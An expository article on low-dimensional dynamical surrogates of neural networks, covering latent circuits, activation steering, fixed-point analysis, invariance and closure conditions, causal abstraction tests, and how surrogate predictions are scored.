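# Low-dimensional dynamical surrogates for predicting how neural networks respond to interventions

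## What a low-dimensional surrogate of a neural network is

An artificial neural network computes by passing numbers between many simple units. A unit's activation is the number it holds while the network processes a particular input. The weights are the strengths of the connections between units, and they are set by training. A large network has thousands of activations at any moment, and these, together with any new input, determine the next activations. The network is therefore a dynamical system, meaning that it has a state and a rule for how the state changes. A low-dimensional surrogate is a second, much smaller dynamical system, with between one and a few dozen variables, used to predict what the network will output when someone changes its activations or weights.

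### States, and what counts as time

In a recurrent network the units feed back into one another, so the activations keep changing even while the input stays constant. The state $y$ is the list of all the activations. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, work with a 50-unit network whose update rule has a common form:

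$$\dot{y} = -y + f(W_{rec}\,y + W_{in}\,s)$$

Here $\dot{y}$ is the rate of change of the state, $s$ is the task input, $W_{rec}$ holds the weights between units, $W_{in}$ holds the weights from the inputs, and $f$ sets negative numbers to zero. Each activation decays on its own, and the weighted sum of the inputs and the other units' activations can push it back up. A readout then turns the state into the output $z$.

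A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, has no such loop. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the picture of this vector, carried from layer to layer, as the token's residual stream. The layers can then stand in for time. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) recorded the last token's 4,096 activations twice in each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, giving a path of 64 steps. Most activations correlated strongly from one step to the next, above 0.8 even in the earliest layers. Some of that continuity follows from the architecture, since each layer only adds to the existing vector.

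The analogy between layers and time steps is imperfect. Every layer has its own weights, so the update rule changes at each step. The number of layers is also finite, so *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) uses finite versions of quantities that dynamical systems theory defines in the limit of infinite time. A more practical difficulty is that one token's vector is only part of the state, because attention (the part of a layer that moves information between tokens) brings in the vectors of earlier tokens. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (Nettasinghe and Joseph, 2026) handles this by freezing every token except the last.

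Tokens can also serve as time steps. A language model generates a token, takes it as input and generates the next, so its behaviour develops over the length of a text. The state then has to include everything the model retains from earlier tokens.

### The parts of a surrogate

Langdon and Engel's surrogate is a good one to take apart. They trained their network on a task in which a stimulus has both a colour and a direction of motion, a cue tells the network which of the two matters, and the network must choose left or right. The surrogate has eight latent variables $x$, two each for the cue, the colour, the motion and the choice. Its parts are:

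- An embedding, $y = Qx$. The matrix $Q$ has 50 rows and eight columns, and turns the latent variables into a pattern of activity over the 50 units. Its columns have length one and stand at right angles to each other, so the transpose gives the encoder, $x = Q^{T}y$, which goes from activity to latent variables.
- An update rule, $\dot{x} = -x + f(w_{rec}\,x + w_{in}\,s)$, of the same form as the network's but with an eight-by-eight matrix of connections.
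- A readout, $z = w_{out}\,x$.
- A rule that translates an intervention on the network into one on the surrogate, or the reverse.

Langdon and Engel fit the three equations together by searching for the matrices that minimise $\lVert y - Qx \rVert + \lVert z - w_{out}\,x \rVert$, summed over trials and time steps. The fit therefore penalises errors in both the internal activity and the output.

A good fit does not automatically supply the translation rule. In the latent circuit, strengthening the connection from variable $j$ to variable $i$ by $\delta$ corresponds to adding $\delta\, q_i q_j^{T}$ to $W_{rec}$, where $q_i$ is the $i$-th column of $Q$. Changing one number in the surrogate therefore corresponds to a coordinated change in up to 2,500 of the network's weights.

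For language models, Nettasinghe and Joseph translate in the other direction. Their 32 latent variables describe how far the last token has departed from its operating trajectory, the path it follows when nobody intervenes. If someone adds the vector $v_\ell$ with strength $u_\ell$ before layer $\ell$, the surrogate moves by

$$x_{\ell+1} \approx \bar{A}_\ell\, x_\ell + \bar{B}_\ell\, u_\ell, \qquad \bar{B}_\ell = P_{\ell+1}^{T} A_\ell v_\ell .$$

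$A_\ell$ is the Jacobian, the matrix that maps a small change in the state at one layer to the resulting change at the next. $P_{\ell+1}^{T}$ is the encoder, and $\bar{A}_\ell$ is the Jacobian compressed to 32 rows and columns.

Some interventions on the network have no clean counterpart in the surrogate. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), a survey, notes that a change to low-level variables may touch only some of the variables that a high-level variable groups together. For instance, silencing one unit out of 50 may disturb several latent variables slightly without setting any of them to a definite value. With a linear encoder, adding a vector perpendicular to the columns of $Q$ leaves the latent variables unchanged, so the surrogate predicts no effect, whatever the network does. Exact prediction needs further conditions on how the two update rules fit together.

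Modellers of other complex systems have had to state the same rule explicitly. *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (2023) defines a set of permitted interventions on a simulated epidemic, including a lockdown that holds one parameter at zero for a few time steps. It then maps each intervention to a corresponding one in the surrogate.

### Kinds of intervention

The mildest intervention adds a vector to the state, $y \leftarrow y + \alpha d$, where $d$ is a direction and $\alpha$ a strength. In language models this is called steering. For example, to make a model's text more positive, one can subtract its average activation on negative sentences from its average activation on positive ones, and add the difference to its activations while it runs.

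Researchers also replace some of a network's activity with values from another run. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls this an interchange intervention. In the colour and motion task, one could record the activity that carries the cue on a "judge the motion" trial, paste it into a "judge the colour" trial, and see whether the network now answers based on motion.

Silencing sets chosen units to zero. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives the equivalent formula for a direction $d$ of length one, $y \leftarrow y - (y \cdot d)\,d$. This removes the component of the state $y$ along $d$ and leaves the rest unchanged.

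Changing weights, by contrast, alters the update rule itself, so it affects every later step. For example, one can weaken the connections through which the cue suppresses the irrelevant feature, using the latent circuit's translation rule to identify which weights to change.

After an additive intervention, a variable's state still depends on its state before the intervention. A hard intervention overwrites the variable and removes that dependence, as silencing and interchange both do for the variables they touch. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) treats hardness as a matter of degree that depends on the technique. Fitting a surrogate only to additive interventions may not require it to separate a variable's effects from those of earlier states.

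### What people want a surrogate for

One use of a surrogate is to choose an intervention without trying them all. Steering a language model requires choosing which layer to intervene at and how strongly, and Nettasinghe and Joseph observe that current practice relies on sweeps through the layers, fixed schedules and other rules of thumb. A linear surrogate gives the gain at every layer (the change in output per unit of intervention there) by multiplying small matrices, and these gains can be used to calculate how to spread an intervention over several layers while keeping its total size as small as possible. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) likewise computes its steering input from a linear model of the layers.

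Fitting the surrogate also takes computation, though. Nettasinghe and Joseph estimate its matrices around a particular prompt by finite differences, nudging the state and measuring the response. A direct sweep needs only two runs per layer to find the best layer for a single direction on a single prompt. The surrogate is worth fitting when it can be used for many questions, or when its predictions hold on prompts it wasn't fitted on.

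The other use of a surrogate is to test whether an account of a mechanism is right. Fernando and Guitchounts define understanding a model roughly as being able to predict, in a wide range of cases, how a particular change to its input or to the model itself would affect its output. A surrogate turns an account into these predictions. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a test that makes matching interventions on the network and on the proposed high-level model, then counts how often the two respond alike. A close fit to recorded activity cannot replace this test, because different mechanisms can produce the same recordings. Langdon and Engel make the same point about their own method, and they check the circuit by changing the network's weights and observing its choices.

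### Probes and distilled networks

A probe is a small model, often a linear regression, that reads a variable off the activations, such as whether a sentence is toxic. It has no update rule, so it cannot predict what happens to the variable next or what would follow if someone changed it. A probe can also read a variable that plays no part in producing the output. On the colour and motion task, earlier methods that looked for directions correlated with each task variable found little suppression of the irrelevant feature, whereas in Langdon and Engel's circuit the cue inhibits that feature. They attribute the disagreement to the earlier methods' omission of interactions between variables.

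The Jacobian lens is a borderline case. It averages the Jacobian from one layer to a much later one over many prompts. Unlike a probe, it can therefore estimate how adding a small vector at the first layer changes the later one, but it maps directly between the two layers, with no latent variables to follow in between. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* warns that a Jacobian is accurate only near the point where it is computed, and that the average of many Jacobians may not resemble any of them.

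A distilled network is a smaller network trained to copy a larger one's outputs. Confusingly, people who work with simulations call the equivalent a surrogate model. *Situating Agent-Based Modelling in Population Health Research* (2020) describes neural networks that learn to reproduce a simulator's results with a fraction of the computation, and recommends returning to the simulator for an explanation. A distilled network's internal activity need not correspond to anything in the original. There is no encoder between the two networks, so there is no place in the copy to apply a change made to a particular unit in the original.

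### Fixed points, where the idea began

Much of this work descends from Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, which appeared in the journal *Neural Computation* in 2013. Recurrent networks had become trainable, but nobody knew how the trained ones did their tasks. Sussillo and Barak wrote the network as $\dot{y} = F(y)$ and expanded $F$ around a point $y^*$:

$$F(y^* + \delta y) = F(y^*) + F'(y^*)\,\delta y + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta y\,F''(y^*)\,\delta y + \dots$$

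At a fixed point the state does not change, so the first term is zero. The third term is negligible for small $\delta y$. This leaves a linear system whose Jacobian $F'(y^*)$ determines which small disturbances die out and which grow. To find fixed points, they minimised $q(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}|F(y)|^2$, half the squared speed of the state, starting from many points along the paths the network normally follows. When the minimum was small but above zero, they had found a slow point, and they argued that the linear description is useful there too.

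Researchers tested this on a 1,000-unit network that stores three bits, using input pulses to set each bit to +1 or −1. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits. Others were saddles, which attract the network's state along every direction but one and repel it along that one. As the researchers increased the size of a pulse from zero, the network's state passed closer to a saddle until the pulse was large enough for the state to settle into the new memory.

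A second network, with 100 units, had to output the average of the last two input pulses. Sussillo and Barak came close to building a surrogate for it by replacing it with a sequence of linear systems, using at each moment the linear dynamics of the nearest slow point. They compared this approximation with the network after single pulses. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing the new value and 0.074 for moving the previous value into the older slot. But each linear system still had 100 variables, although all but two of its modes of activity decayed quickly. The comparison also varied the pulses and starting states without changing activity during a run.

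Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, object that the threshold for calling a point slow is subjective, and that linear approximations are valid near fixed points but not near slow ones. The second objection applies a stricter standard than Sussillo and Barak did. They required only that the leftover drift be negligible over the length of a task. One linear system also cannot have several separate fixed points, so it cannot describe the switch from one memory to another, and this limit is harder to avoid.

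### Why a surrogate needs a stated range

A surrogate that is both small and accurate usually achieves this by covering less of the original system's behavior. The clearest example is in *Network-neuron interactions underlying sensory responses of layer 5 pyramidal tract neurons* (Bast, Fruengel et al., 2024), which starts from detailed simulations of a type of neuron in the part of a rat's cortex that processes signals from its whiskers. Each neuron receives input from thousands of others, and the simulation needs partial differential equations to describe how the neuron's branches respond.

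The model sorts incoming signals by timing (in 1-millisecond steps), by distance from the cell body (in 50-micrometre steps), and by whether they excite or inhibit the cell. It adds up these inputs using weights fitted to predict whether the cell would fire, subtracts a penalty if the cell has just fired, and converts the total into a probability of firing. For the cell used to develop the method, the model correctly predicted whether a spike would follow within 25 milliseconds of a whisker's movement in 96.7% of trials. Across seven simulated cells, the mean was 90.9%.

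Those figures hold for one condition, in which someone moves a single whisker of an anaesthetised rat. Bast and colleagues say they chose to give up generality to get a model they could analyse. The reduced model cannot account for bursts of spikes, which are more common in awake animals. Models that cover a wide range of inputs are far more complex; one of them needs a seven-layer network to imitate a single neuron. A later paper from the same group, *An in silico framework for dissecting the mechanistic origins* (Meulemeester, Bast and colleagues, 2026), adds that even the mathematical form of the reduced model may depend on the condition.

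The range has to cover interventions as well as inputs. When Bast and colleagues removed the whisker-driven signals from one group of neighbouring cells, the reduced model responded to fewer whiskers, as the detailed simulation had. An experiment in living rats had already confirmed the detailed simulation's prediction. Removing these signals changes the cell's input but not the cell itself. When they instead weakened one type of receptor in the simulated cell and refitted the reduced model, the weights changed, so the weights fitted to the intact cell no longer described the altered one.

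The same holds for artificial networks. Nettasinghe and Joseph's surrogate describes how small pushes to the last token, along a chosen direction, change the path that a given prompt produces. A larger push or a different prompt may require another surrogate.

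## When a small model can predict an intervention exactly

A surrogate with far fewer variables than the network can still predict some interventions with no error at all. Whether it does depends on how its update rule fits together with the network's. Write the network's rule as $y' = F(y)$ and the surrogate's as $x' = g(x)$, where the prime marks the next step. Two linear units are enough to show what can go right and wrong:

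$$y_1' = 0.9\,y_1 + 2\,y_2, \qquad y_2' = 0.3\,y_2$$

The output $z$ is the activation of unit 1. At each step, unit 1 keeps 90% of its activation and receives twice the activation of unit 2. Unit 2 keeps 30% of its activation and receives nothing from unit 1.

### Invariance

Suppose the network's state lies in the subspace that the embedding describes, so that $y = Qx$. One step of the network leads to $F(Qx)$. One step of the surrogate leads to $g(x)$, which stands for the network state $Q\,g(x)$. The two agree if

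$$F(Qx) = Q\,g(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The new state again has the form $Qx$, so the same argument applies to each step, and after $t$ steps $F^t(Qx) = Q\,g^t(x)$. States that start in the subspace stay in it, and mathematicians call such a subspace invariant.

In the example, $x$ is the value of unit 1 and the surrogate is $x' = 0.9x$. The network moves from $(x, 0)$ to $(0.9x, 0)$, so the surrogate is exact as long as unit 2 is zero. It is also exact after any intervention that changes only unit 1, because the state is still in the subspace.

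If we now add 1 to unit 2, the surrogate predicts no change because it has no variable for that unit. The real network's output rises by 2 after one step and by 2.4 after two ($0.9 \times 2 + 2 \times 0.3$). If unit 2 is silent in every recording of the undisturbed network, the surrogate fits those recordings perfectly, so they cannot reveal the error.

Invariance therefore covers only interventions inside the subspace. Langdon and Engel's latent circuit relies on the continuous-time version of this condition, which they note holds only approximately unless the fit is perfect. A trained network has many directions outside the subspace, and its training doesn't require it to be insensitive to them.

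### Closure

To cover interventions that leave the subspace, start from the encoder $E$ and require

$$E(F(y)) = g(E(y)) \quad \text{for every } y.$$

The left side advances the network one step and then encodes the result, while the right side encodes the state first and then advances the surrogate one step. If the two sides agree for every $y$, including states the network never visits on its own, the surrogate will track the latent variables correctly after an intervention puts the network in any state, provided the surrogate starts from the encoding of that state. In a transformer, the encoder and the surrogate's rule may change from layer to layer.

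Closure is easier to check by testing whether any two states with equal latent variables also have equal latent variables one step later. The encoder "$x$ = unit 1" fails this test because the states $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ both give $x = 1$. One step later, unit 1 is at 0.9 in one case and 2.9 in the other, so no update rule could predict both values from $x = 1$.

A better encoder, $x = y_1 + c\,y_2$, gives unit 2 some weight. After one step, $x$ becomes $0.9\,y_1 + (2 + 0.3c)\,y_2$, and closure with $x' = 0.9x$ requires this to equal $0.9\,y_1 + 0.9c\,y_2$. So $2 + 0.3c = 0.9c$, which gives $c = 10/3$, or about 3.33. The update rule is the same as before. The weight on unit 2 accounts in advance for what unit 2 will pass on to unit 1.

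Here is what happens after someone adds 1 to unit 2. All values are changes relative to the undisturbed run.

| Steps after the intervention | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.027 | 0.008 |
| Output (unit 1) | 0 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.34 | 2.16 |
| Prediction with $x$ = unit 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction with $x$ = unit 1 + 3.33 × unit 2 | 3.33 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.43 | 2.19 |

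The weighted sum differs from the output by exactly 3.33 times unit 2, so the two match once unit 2 has decayed. Before that, the surrogate predicts the output badly, even though it predicts its own latent variable perfectly. Closure doesn't require the latent variable to determine the output. For example, the encoder "$x$ = unit 2", with the rule $x' = 0.3x$, satisfies closure for every intervention but doesn't predict unit 1.

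Predicting the output exactly therefore also requires that the output can be calculated from the latent variables alone. In this example, no single weighted sum of the two units satisfies both this condition and closure. Latent variables that determine the output must determine $y_1$. By closure, they must also determine its next value, $0.9\,y_1 + 2\,y_2$, and therefore $y_2$. A linear surrogate that predicts the output exactly after every intervention would thus need two variables, as many as the network itself. A smaller surrogate either is limited to a shorter list of interventions or, like the weighted sum, has an error that lasts for a few steps.

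The surrogate can predict "every intervention" only if it is given the resulting change in $x$. This is easy for an additive intervention, since adding 1 to unit 2 always adds 3.33 to $x$. A hard intervention that sets unit 2 to a value $k$ changes $x$ by $3.33\,(k - y_2)$. The surrogate doesn't track $y_2$, so someone has to read it off the network at the time of the intervention. Neither condition covers changes to the weights.

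For a linear network with weight matrix $W$ and a surrogate with matrix $G$, invariance is $WQ = QG$ and closure is $EW = GE$. If $W$ is symmetric and $Q$ has orthonormal columns, the encoder $Q^T$ satisfies closure whenever $Q$ satisfies invariance. This fails in the example because $W$ is not symmetric: unit 2 drives unit 1, but unit 1 does not drive unit 2. Such one-way connections are common in trained networks, so an encoder that only reverses the embedding may miss activity that is about to affect the output.

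### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction addresses the same question more generally. It treats both the network and the small model as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. The network's variables might be the activations at every layer or time step. The small, high-level model might be a surrogate, or a short algorithm that someone thinks the network carries out.

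Two maps connect the levels. The state map $\tau$ corresponds to the encoder, and the intervention map $\omega$ to the rule that translates an intervention $I$ on the network into one on the small model. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, give the requirement for models without randomness, with $L$ for the low-level model and $H$ for the high-level one:

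$$\tau\big(\text{Solve}(L^{I})\big) = \text{Solve}\big(H^{\omega(I)}\big)$$

"Solve" means the values of all the variables after the model has run. For every intervention in a stated set, intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention first and then running the high-level model with it.

Whether a small model is an abstraction of a network depends on which interventions are in the set. If the set contains only changes to unit 1, the surrogate $x' = 0.9x$, with $x$ = unit 1, is a perfect abstraction of the two-unit network. It is no longer one if the set also includes changes to unit 2.

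The choice of coordinates also matters, at least for hard interventions. Zaghw and colleagues give an example with two binary variables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Suppose a new description keeps $X_2$ but replaces $X_1$ with a variable that is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match. Setting $X_1$ to 0 then becomes copying $X_2$ into the new variable. The two routes still agree, but the intervention no longer sets a variable to a constant. The two-unit network has the same difficulty. Its dynamics separate into two independent equations when written in terms of the weighted sum $x$ and unit 2, but setting unit 2 to a new value also changes $x$ unless one also changes unit 1 to compensate.

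Zaghw and colleagues consider the case where each high-level variable has its own block of low-level coordinates. They prove that any invertible change within a block preserves every abstraction built on those blocks, as does reordering the coordinates, provided one keeps track of which coordinates belong to which variable. Every other change of coordinates breaks at least one such abstraction. Two researchers can therefore fit encoders that output very different numbers and still agree about every intervention on whole blocks.

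### Testing an abstraction on a trained network

Researchers usually test an abstraction with interchange interventions. They replace some of the network's activity with activity from another run, make the matching swap in the high-level model, and compare the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of cases in which the outputs agree.

The relevant activity is rarely confined to a few units, so the researcher also has to find where to paste. Distributed alignment search, a method that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, learns the place by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed. In the version that Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, use, it learns a matrix $R$ with perpendicular columns of length one and changes the state by

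$$y \leftarrow y + RR^{T}(y_c - y),$$

where $y_c$ is the state from the other run. This replaces the part of $y$ inside the subspace and leaves the rest alone. Training adjusts $R$ until the network's output matches the output that the high-level model gives after the swap.

Feucht and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as "what month is six months after August?". If a subspace holds the starting month, pasting its contents from a question about six months after October into one about two months after April should produce "December". Eight-dimensional subspaces produced the expected answer with over 95% accuracy just before the second half of layer 18. Right after that half-layer, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 points, which suggests the model had combined the month with the offset. The researchers also pasted the result of "6+8=" into questions about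 months, and the model answered "February" about as reliably as it answers such questions normally. They conclude that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later converts 14 into a month.

This kind of test is weaker than closure in two respects. It compares only final outputs, so it doesn't check that the subspace evolves from layer to layer as a surrogate's update rule would require. It also pastes only activity that some input produces. If every input leaves unit 2 of the small network at zero, swapping activity between runs can't reveal that unit 2 matters.

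### A flexible enough map fits anything

Most work with distributed alignment search uses only rotations or other linear maps, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed any invertible map from a layer's activations to new coordinates, with interchange interventions on those coordinates. They proved that, under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves the task.

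The assumptions are fairly mild. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Different inputs must lead to different states at every layer. For each possible output, every layer must have some state that leads to it. The network must have enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer. It must also perform the task correctly.

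In outline, the proof works because a state that differs for every input contains all the information about the input. The map can therefore compute any variable the algorithm needs, put it in one coordinate and keep everything else in the remaining coordinates. When someone overwrites that coordinate, the inverse map only has to return a network state that produces the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. The map therefore carries out the algorithm itself, and the network only converts the resulting state into an output.

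Experiments showed that such maps can also be learned. In one task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of vectors matched, meaning that the vectors were equal within both pairs or unequal within both. With linear maps, the interchange accuracy of two proposed algorithms dropped at the third layer, as earlier work had also found. Accuracy was close to perfect at every layer with nonlinear maps, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the map. In a task with a yes-or-no answer, a nonlinear map even reached over 80% interchange accuracy on a network with random weights.

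The language model results are starker. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Sutter and colleagues aligned it with open language models from the Pythia family, which had between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The alignment was perfect for randomly initialised models of every size. A network with random weights doesn't carry out this algorithm in any useful sense, and the theorem doesn't apply to it because it fails the task.

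Two findings make this problem less serious. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low, so the map had learned something about particular names. The theorem proves only that a map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Accuracy for one algorithm in the vector task also stayed near 50% under every map they tried. They attribute this to the nonlinear map being too small, and if they are right, the failure is evidence about the map more than about the network.

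The number of latent variables in a surrogate means little if the encoder is unrestricted. In the two-unit network, exact prediction of the output required latent variables that determine both units. A linear encoder needs two numbers for this, but a nonlinear encoder can pack both values into one number by alternating their decimal digits, so that 0.52 and 0.17 become 0.5127. An update rule that unpacks the digits, applies the weights and packs the result again satisfies closure exactly. This surrogate predicts the effect of every intervention exactly with one variable, but it is no simpler than the network because its update rule still computes both units.

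A surrogate's accuracy is therefore evidence about the network only if the encoder and the update rule are too simple to do the task on their own. Linear maps are the usual choice. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability, while an eight-layer nonlinear map scored near 100% throughout. Sutter and colleagues say this intuitively favours linear maps, but they cannot justify the intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also have learned part of the task.

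Even with a linear map, the resulting account of the model can be false. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a language model. The neuron records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine, and nothing else in the model uses it. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. An interchange intervention along a direction halfway between the two writes half of any difference in the gender neuron into the direction that controls the verb, so replacing "man" with "woman" can turn "is" into "are". The test then seems to show that the model links gender to verb number, a rule it has never used. The researchers found features of this kind in real language models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. In the imagined model,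 a wider set of interventions would expose the mistake, since changing the gender neuron alone has no effect on the verb.

Linear encoders may also fail to capture variables that networks store nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points to small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, whose representations are clearly nonlinear, but it reported no known case of a nonlinearly represented causal variable in pretrained large language models. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as nonlinear. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which Sutter and colleagues count as nonlinear, but a circle lies in a plane, so a linear encoder with two latent variables can capture it.

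### Discovering an abstraction without proposing one

All of these tests start with an algorithm that a person has proposed. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the high-level model from low-level measurements alone. This problem has many solutions without further assumptions, so they restrict the form of the network's causal connections.

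The main assumption is that low-level variables influence each other only through a small number of hidden factors. Some variables feed into a factor, and the factor drives others. If the true factors are known, the model over the factors alone is a causal abstraction of the full system. Setting a low-level variable to a constant then corresponds to changing the rule for each factor it feeds into, and the factor model with those changes gives the same factor values as the full system under the intervention.

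Finding the factors requires a second assumption. Each factor must have at least one variable that feeds into it and no other factor, and at least one variable that it alone drives. Saulus and colleagues call these variables anchors, and they needn't be known in advance. The graph of influences between low-level variables then determines the factors' connections uniquely, apart from the order in which the factors are listed. Recovering that graph from data requires the usual conditions of causal discovery, such as no unmeasured common causes, and at least two inputs to each factor.

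The two-unit network shows what goes wrong without anchors. Over one time step, unit 1 connects to itself, and unit 2 connects to both itself and unit 1. A single factor can't represent these three connections without adding a fourth, from unit 1 to unit 2. Two factors can, but in more than one way. One factor could combine both units to drive unit 1 while the other connects unit 2 to itself. Or one could connect unit 1 to itself while the other connects unit 2 to both units. In each version one factor lacks an anchor, and we can't tell from the connections alone which version is right.

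Even with anchors, each factor's values are fixed only up to an arbitrary one-to-one relabelling. If the map from low-level variables to the factors is linear, the relabelling can only rescale and shift the values. This result doesn't contradict the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, which places no such limits on the map. Here too, restrictions chosen in advance make the answer informative.

In simulations where the true factors were known and at least one of the maps into or out of them was linear, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. This average is less impressive given that, in one group of these simulations, mixing the true factors together with a random rotation still gave correlations of 0.64 to 0.70, compared with 0.73 to 0.93 for the learned factors. When both maps were nonlinear, the average fell to 0.63, as expected if the factors can be recovered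 only up to a nonlinear relabelling.

Saulus and colleagues then studied five small trained networks that decide whether a number is divisible by 6. They recorded the 96 hidden activations and used their method to extract three factors. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. Divisibility by 3 was much harder to find, scoring 0.32 on a measure that allows for nonlinear relationships, although irrelevant concepts such as divisibility by 7 scored at most 0.14. A low score is ambiguous because the network may be using a shortcut instead of checking for divisibility by 3. The user also has to choose the number of factors, and the theory assumes that this number is correct. Saulus and colleagues have not yet tested whether changing a discovered factor changes a network's output as the high-level model predicts.

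## How a surrogate's predictions are scored

A surrogate much smaller than its network rarely meets the conditions for exact prediction, so researchers need to measure how far off its predictions are. Most of the scores come from neuroscience, where nobody can observe the true dynamics. They are easier to apply to artificial networks, because researchers can record the network's whole state.

### Four scores, from easiest to hardest

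The easiest test is reconstruction, in which recorded activity passes through the encoder and back through the embedding. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* scores this by the correlation between the reconstructed and the recorded activity, on trials kept out of the fit. Other work uses

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (z - \hat{z})^2}{\sum (z - \bar{z})^2},$$

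where $z$ is the true value, $\hat{z}$ the prediction and $\bar{z}$ the average of the true values. A perfect prediction scores 1, always predicting the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

Co-smoothing is a stricter version that hides some units and requires the surrogate to predict them from the others. It is the main score of the Neural Latents Benchmark, a set of brain recordings. The survey *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026) describes the benchmark as foundational for the field.

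A surrogate can pass either test with the wrong update rule. Suppose a unit keeps 90% of its activation at each step, while its surrogate has the rule $x' = 0.5x$:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Reconstruction | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Rollout | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Reconstruction is perfect because the encoder reads the unit at every step, so the update rule doesn't affect the score. In a rollout, the surrogate is given only the starting state and computes the later states with its update rule, so the rule's error affects the predictions. The rollout's correlation with the network's activity is still 0.95, even though by step 4 the prediction is less than a tenth of the true value.

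Rollout accuracy covers only the states that the network visits during the test, which may not include those an intervention would lead to. It can also be low for a good surrogate if the system is chaotic, because small errors then grow quickly. *When predict can also explain* (Dabholkar and Barak, 2024) cites a case in which a model with good latent variables predicted badly for this reason.

When the true latent variables are known, as in a simulation, one can compare the surrogate's latent variables with them directly. The order and units of latent variables are arbitrary, so *Identifying Neural Dynamics* first matches each one to a true variable, then rescales and shifts it. A trained network has no definitive set of latent variables, so State $R^2$ instead measures how much of the variation in the surrogate's latent variables a linear map from the network's true activity can explain.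 A surrogate that tracks only one of three important variables can get a perfect State $R^2$, so the score is useful only alongside a measure of reconstruction.

The hardest test, and the closest to what a surrogate is for, uses interventions left out of the fit. These may be new runs of a familiar intervention, or interventions with a new strength, combination or location. *Identifying Neural Dynamics* fitted linear and nonlinear surrogates to recordings from an epilepsy patient whose brain received electrical pulses. For new pulses at familiar sites, the two surrogates reconstructed the activity equally well, but the nonlinear one's rollouts were more accurate. At a site left out of the fit, rollout accuracy was 0.71 for the nonlinear surrogate and 0.37 for the linear one. That site was only 3.5 millimetres from a familiar one and supplied ten trials, so the result is weak evidence about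 more distant sites.

### Why reconstruction misleads

In simulations from the same work, rollout accuracy closely followed the accuracy of the latent variables, but reconstruction accuracy stayed near its maximum even when the latent variables were wrong.

One cause is an encoder that computes what the update rule should compute, as in the table above. Another is an embedding that maps different latent states to the same activity. The surrogate can then add latent variables that help it fit the data but correspond to nothing in the network. *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery* (Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues, 2023) presents ODIN, a model designed to prevent this. ODIN pads the latent state with zeros until it has one entry per unit, then transforms the result nonlinearly in 20 small, approximately reversible steps, so different latent states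 nearly always produce different activity.

In one simulation, a known system with three variables drove 12 neurons, and 75 models were fitted with three kinds of embedding and five numbers of latent variables. With the correct number, three, the mean State $R^2$ was 0.70 for linear embeddings, 0.89 for an ordinary neural network and 0.93 for ODIN. With more than three, the ordinary network's score fell quickly while ODIN's stayed high, which is useful because the correct number is usually unknown. In a separate test where the true embedding was linear, linear models with ten latent variables used only about four directions to reconstruct the activity. The other six had no effect on the reconstruction, yet models with more than three latent variables still reconstructed the activity best.

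On recordings from a monkey's motor cortex, ODIN with 10 latent variables scored higher at co-smoothing than a linear embedding with 25 (0.333 against 0.287 bits per spike). The score measures improvement over predicting each neuron's average rate. Another model with 100 latent variables scored higher still, but the true latent variables are unknown for these recordings, so we can't check whether the model's extra variables were real.

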